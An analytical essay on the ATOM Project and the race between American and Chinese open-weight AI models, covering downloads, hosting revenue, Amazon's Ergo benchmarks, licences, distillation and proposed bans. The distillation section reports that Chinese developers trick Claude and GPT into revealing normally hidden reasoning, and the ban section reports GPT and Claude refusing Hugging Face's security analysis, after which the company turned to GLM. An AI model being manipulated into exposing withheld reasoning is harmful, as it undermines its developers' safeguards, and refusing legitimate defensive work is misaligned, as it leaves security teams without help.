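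In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out that Hugging Face had just published a report with a count of 2.045 billion for Qwen in 2026. Alibaba's number is almost 50% higher.

News reports differed on what the 3 billion downloads covered. In *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, Rai (2026) wrote that the downloads came in the previous six months. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, described the figure in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) as a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope.

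Alibaba's claim fits the other evidence better as an all-time total than as a six-month one. By the ATOM Project's count, Qwen had between 600 and 700 million downloads before 2026. Adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million gives about 2.7 billion, so ModelScope and other sites would need to supply only another 300 million or so. If the claim covers only six months, they would need to supply about a billion, and probably more. The claim is therefore believable as an all-time total, but it isn't comparable to Google's or Meta's 2026 downloads on Hugging Face alone.

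Counts of derivatives also depend on the definition, though Qwen comes first whichever one is used. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives for the Qwen family, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. By August its figure for Qwen was 151,448, against 82,506 for Google, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research.

### What revenue adds

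Money should be a better guide, since few companies keep paying for a model they don't use. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise" and looks at Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, three companies that run open models for customers. The amount of text they process has grown almost exponentially. Fireworks announced that it handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models adapted for individual customers, which is use that Hugging Face can't measure.

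Revenue at the companies that specialise in running open models has grown quickly too. Fireworks passed $800 million in annualised revenue, up from $250 million the previous October, according to Newcomer. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, reports that both Fireworks and Together had passed $1 billion by August 2026, and puts Anthropic at $30 billion after the first quarter. Customers are clearly paying to use open models, but these companies still earn far less than Anthropic, a leading closed developer.

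Open models look much better when measured by their share of tokens. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week of mid-2026. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of Vercel's tokens in August but received only 14% of the estimated spending, which implies that a token from an open model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. These totals don't show whether customers are getting excellent value or are giving open models the easier work and paying more for the jobs that matter most.

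None of these revenue figures separates Chinese models from American ones. Lambert says he hasn't seen the big cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, break down their usage by type of model. When Fireworks sells access to a Chinese model, the revenue goes to an American company, and the Chinese developer may get nothing unless the licence requires a payment.

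## Have American open models caught up since the project began?

American open models have not quite caught up. By December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was close to the best Chinese one at coding but still lost most of the public comparisons. The newer American developers were much further behind in downloads when the ATOM Project last published totals, in March 2026.

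### Where America stood when the project began

Lambert wrote the memo after a run of strong Chinese releases in the summer of 2025, but China had taken the lead in quality before then. *The ATOM Report*, which he wrote with Brand, tracks the best open model from each region on two public leaderboards. On one, Arena, China's best model passed America's in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Chinese models passed American ones in downloads seven months later.

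On Arena, a person types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Arena changed its scale in May 2025, and Lambert and Brand add 59.2 points to all earlier scores to make up for it. That can't have produced the crossing in December 2024, because American and Chinese models get the same 59.2 points. Arena's overall rating does measure which answer people like, though, and a pleasant answer can contain code that doesn't run.

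The second leaderboard is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines scores on standard tests into one number. The firm changes the tests as leading models master them, so scores from different versions cannot be compared, and a lower score on a newer version does not show that open models got worse. *The ATOM Report* shows China's best open model reaching 68.4 by January 2026. On version 4.0 of the index, the leading open model was Z.ai's GLM-4.7, with 42. Ergo scored about 38 on version 5.

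Lambert and Brand find that China's lead is smaller on these leaderboards than in adoption. They suggest that a small advantage in quality can produce a large one in adoption, since people tend to pick the best model available. This explanation fits DeepSeek better than Qwen.

### American releases since the memo

OpenAI released GPT-OSS, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025. Ai2's Olmo 3 followed later that year. It was fully open, as Lambert's original plan required, but much smaller than DeepSeek V3. Nvidia built up its Nemotron 3 family over the following months. Lambert was not very impressed by these releases. The timeline of key open-weight models in Lambert's October 2026 Harvard lecture has nine Chinese releases from 2025 and 2026 and one American release, GPT-OSS.

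In July 2026, on the podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand ranked Moonshot and Z.ai highest, with DeepSeek and Qwen close behind, and could not find an American company for their top five. Lambert guessed that an American company would join the leading group by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection. Thinking Machines had just released Inkling, which has about a trillion parameters and what Lambert called "decent but not frontier scores". Reflection had not yet released anything. It released Beam, its first model in this comparison, on 5 October, and Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small a month later.

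Amazon, which Lambert had not named, came closest. It closed its artificial general intelligence laboratory in July, then released Ergo on 1 December. Ergo is a text-only model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) called it the best American open-weight model "in a while".

Lambert put Ergo at about 38 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 perhaps in the low 30s. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) also has Ergo at 38 but gives Kimi 47, a figure it takes from The Register. Either figure for Kimi leaves the three models in the same order, but at 47 Kimi would lead Ergo by nine points, which is probably more than Ergo's lead over GLM 5.3.

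Amazon (2026) published a more detailed comparison. Its benchmarks include DeepSWE, which tests software engineering; Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal; GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks such as writing reports; and AI SWE, Amazon's private set of engineering tasks.

| Open-weight model | Country | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GDPval-AA | AI SWE (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
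| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 63.3 | 89.0 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | US | 74.2 | 46.2 | 86.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 69.5 | 36.9 | 87.4 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 67.3 | 12.9 | 88.4 | 51.3 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | US | 56.6 | 5.1 | 86.3 | 28.1 |
| Beam | US | 42.0 | 4.5 | 81.9 | 26.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 3.7 | 0.0 | 78.7 | 4.1 |

Kimi beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison but loses to it on all three of Amazon's private tests. The public results are the safer guide, because outsiders can't check the private tests and Amazon drew those tasks from its own businesses, presumably the kind of work it built Ergo to do. Amazon argues that the private tests are the most objective because it kept their data out of training, which does guard against a model having seen the answers. On the public tests, Ergo ranks behind Kimi and ahead of GLM 5.3, which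 it beats on eight of the nine.

Ergo's advantage is also narrower than the coding scores suggest. On GDPval-AA it scores below both Chinese models and two of the American ones, though the scores are close. Amazon ran most of the tests itself, but Nemotron's very low scores probably reflect a real weakness rather than a faulty set-up. In an office-automation test on an independent leaderboard, Nemotron scored only 3.0 and Ergo 70.0. Nvidia released a newer model, Nemotron 4 Super, on the same day as Ergo, too late for the comparison.

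Amazon's comparison includes no models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so Ergo may not be the second-best open model in the world, even at coding. Still, the evidence supports the claim that an American company is again competing near the top, about 16 months after Lambert asked for results within six to twelve months.

### Adoption has moved more slowly

The newer American entrants' models were downloaded about 56 million times between August 2025 and late March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*. Nvidia accounted for 30.7 million of these downloads, Ai2 for 14.8 million and IBM for 8.6 million. OpenAI's models, which Lambert and Brand count separately, had been downloaded 79 million times since July 2025.

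Lambert and Brand compare the 56 million downloads with Qwen's cumulative total, which is a little unfair to the newcomers because that total goes back to 2023. Even between September 2025 and March 2026 alone, Qwen's total grew by about 617 million, or roughly eleven downloads for each one that went to Nvidia, Ai2, IBM and the smaller entrants.

OpenAI's result is more encouraging. GPT-OSS did well for its size on the Relative Adoption Metric, and by 23 May its two main versions had 106 million downloads. If the report counts them the same way in both places, they added about 27 million in roughly eight weeks, a faster rate than their average since release. Together, OpenAI and the newer entrants had passed DeepSeek, which had 118 million downloads since July 2025. That is a smaller achievement than DeepSeek's fame suggests, since Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone.

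In February 2026, developers who adapted American models were still mostly using old ones. American models accounted for about 26% of new derivatives that month, compared with 70% for Chinese models and 4% for European ones. Meta's Llama had 11% and Google's Gemma had been holding at around 10%, even though neither company had released much in the previous year. All other American families, including GPT-OSS, Olmo and Nemotron, shared the remaining 5% or so.

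By July, Lambert thought that Gemma was matching Qwen in adoption. That can only be true of individual models of similar size and age, because by Hugging Face's count in August, Qwen had about five times as many downloads in 2026 as all of Google's models. Lambert also doubted that Gemma was as easy to use in research, because researchers have designed so many methods around small Qwen models.

Ergo doesn't help much with that. According to KIberblick, its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre GPUs, depending on the type of GPU. A graduate student with one GPU will keep using Qwen, however well Ergo scores on a leaderboard. Lambert has been pressing Nvidia to release small models like Alibaba's, which would probably help the scientists in the memo more than another trillion-parameter model. Thinking Machines plans to make models that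 customers can easily fine-tune. Lambert recommends this approach to most open-model builders because he thinks being easy to adapt matters more for adoption than having the best scores.

### Licences that ask for a share

Ergo's weights are free to download, but Amazon did not release them under a standard open-source licence. On *Podcast #21*, Brand called the terms a "revenue-sharing license" and said such licences were becoming more common. Anyone may use Ergo commercially, modify it and sell the result, but a company that sells access to it over the internet needs a separate contract with Amazon once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. KIberblick points out that the threshold applies to the whole corporate group's revenue, so a large firm with a small hosting business would exceed it immediately.

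Ergo's licence fits poorly with the project's preference for permissive licences. Lambert and Brand attribute part of Llama 3's success to its permissive terms, and the project's website lists restrictive licences among the weaknesses of American releases. The licence would barely affect a researcher or company running Ergo for itself. It would affect Fireworks and Together AI, because both are far above the threshold and few customers can run a model of this size without a host. Amazon sells access to Ergo through its own cloud, so the licence gives it some control over its competitors' prices.

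The memo never settled who would keep paying for open models. If hosts that profit from a model share the proceeds with its developer, the developer has a reason to release another one. Lambert calls whether this arrangement works for the companies using it a crucial question, because the answer will show whether they can keep releasing models. A permissive licence is less useful to users if the developer stops after one model.

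Not all Chinese developers have kept their licences permissive either. Brand noted in July that MiniMax had made its licences more and more restrictive. Tencent, by contrast, dropped a custom licence that had barred users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

### How much does distillation explain?

If Chinese models are good mainly because their makers copied American ones, giving American laboratories more GPUs would not address the cause. This kind of copying is called distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. TNW reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

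Lambert accepts that distillation happens. He says Chinese developers trick Claude and GPT into revealing reasoning that those services normally hide, then use it as examples in supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate what it is shown. But he thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from its own attempts.

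According to Lambert, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has instead argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a developer can use a strong American model to grade each attempt by the model being trained. Lambert replies that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them all with the best closed models would be "insanely expensive" and too slow, and might not work better than a grader the developer built itself.

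The speed argument is stronger than the cost argument. At an assumed ten cents per attempt, grading 30 million attempts would cost $3 million, and even at a dollar each it would cost $30 million. Lambert's illustrative figure for what Moonshot might spend on a next-generation model is $4 billion. A developer could also grade only a sample. But a training run that has to wait for a slow outside service wastes time on thousands of GPUs, even if the grading is cheap.

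Lambert's better evidence comes from open research on supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have repeatedly found that the strongest model's outputs are not always the best training data, and he says the leading open dataset of reasoning examples still relies on QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model. He says he doesn't know whether training Olmo on Claude's reasoning would make it smarter. He and Brand add that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its outputs, and nobody has done so.

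Even so, Lambert concedes that distillation can gain a developer a few months in a particular field, which is substantial when people usually measure the whole gap between open and closed models in months. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits better with what Lambert and Brand saw on a visit to China in April, where they found focused teams of two or three hundred people with few customers to distract them. They also think Chinese developers have gained a lot of computing power, partly by getting round export controls.

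Anthropic and OpenAI later published posts about their defences against distillation, in October and November. If those defences work and Chinese models still keep pace, it will be hard to keep treating distillation as the main reason they do.

Thompson and Lambert disagree less about policy. According to Lambert, Thompson would stop American companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, which would let American open-model developers use the technique too. Lambert likes that conclusion but worries that Thompson's argument for it will mostly persuade people who want to punish the Chinese companies.

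### The July letter and the proposed bans

The announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made that worry more pressing. Washington considered restrictions on Chinese models, and technology companies responded with their open letter. Lambert expected any restriction to work as "a kind of shadow ban", in which companies avoid the models for fear of punishment under rules nobody has spelled out.

He opposes a ban mainly on computer security grounds, arguing that attackers around the world would keep the Chinese models while American companies would lose them. Brand cited an incident at Hugging Face, which had tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse an attack by an AI agent. Their safety rules blocked the requests, so the company used Z.ai's GLM.

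This is a good argument against a ban in July 2026, but it gets weaker as American open models improve. A company that can run Ergo needs GLM less for such work, unless Ergo also refuses it. OpenAI and Anthropic could also loosen restrictions for trusted defenders. The harm to research would last longer, because a ban that covered Qwen would take away the small models that many American experiments depend on.

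Lambert's position is at least not self-serving, since Arcee, the American developer he advises, would face less competition if Washington banned Chinese models.

### What did the project itself change?

GPT-OSS is the most successful American release since the memo, but the memo cannot have caused it. OpenAI released the models one day after the memo and must have spent months working on them. *The ATOM Report* dates the release to September 2025, but Lambert's lecture correctly dates it to August. The White House had already endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan before the memo came out.

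Ergo came out late enough that the project could have influenced its release, but the available evidence suggests other reasons. Amazon says it released the model openly because its customers want to control their own AI. Lambert adds that Amazon's chief executive described customers as worried about long-term dependence on China, and that Amazon, like Nvidia, sells chips and benefits when good models are cheap. These reasons are enough to explain the release without a campaign. Lambert was also surprised by the release, which suggests that he had no hand in it.

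The project's numbers have been more successful than its recommendation. Its download chart has spread widely, giving companies, investors and officials a common set of figures to argue from. But people who cite the chart may already have wanted the policy it supports, so a citation is weak evidence that the chart changed a decision. A funder or official saying that the project's figures led to a particular grant, model or rule would be better evidence.

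It is similarly unclear whether the project influenced the July letter. An Nvidia research director had backed the memo at its launch, so the project may well have helped spread the letter's argument. But Nvidia, which hosts the letter, had an obvious commercial reason of its own to argue for open models. Lambert was still trying to persuade people in September, when he published *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* while preparing what he called "policy-facing writing".
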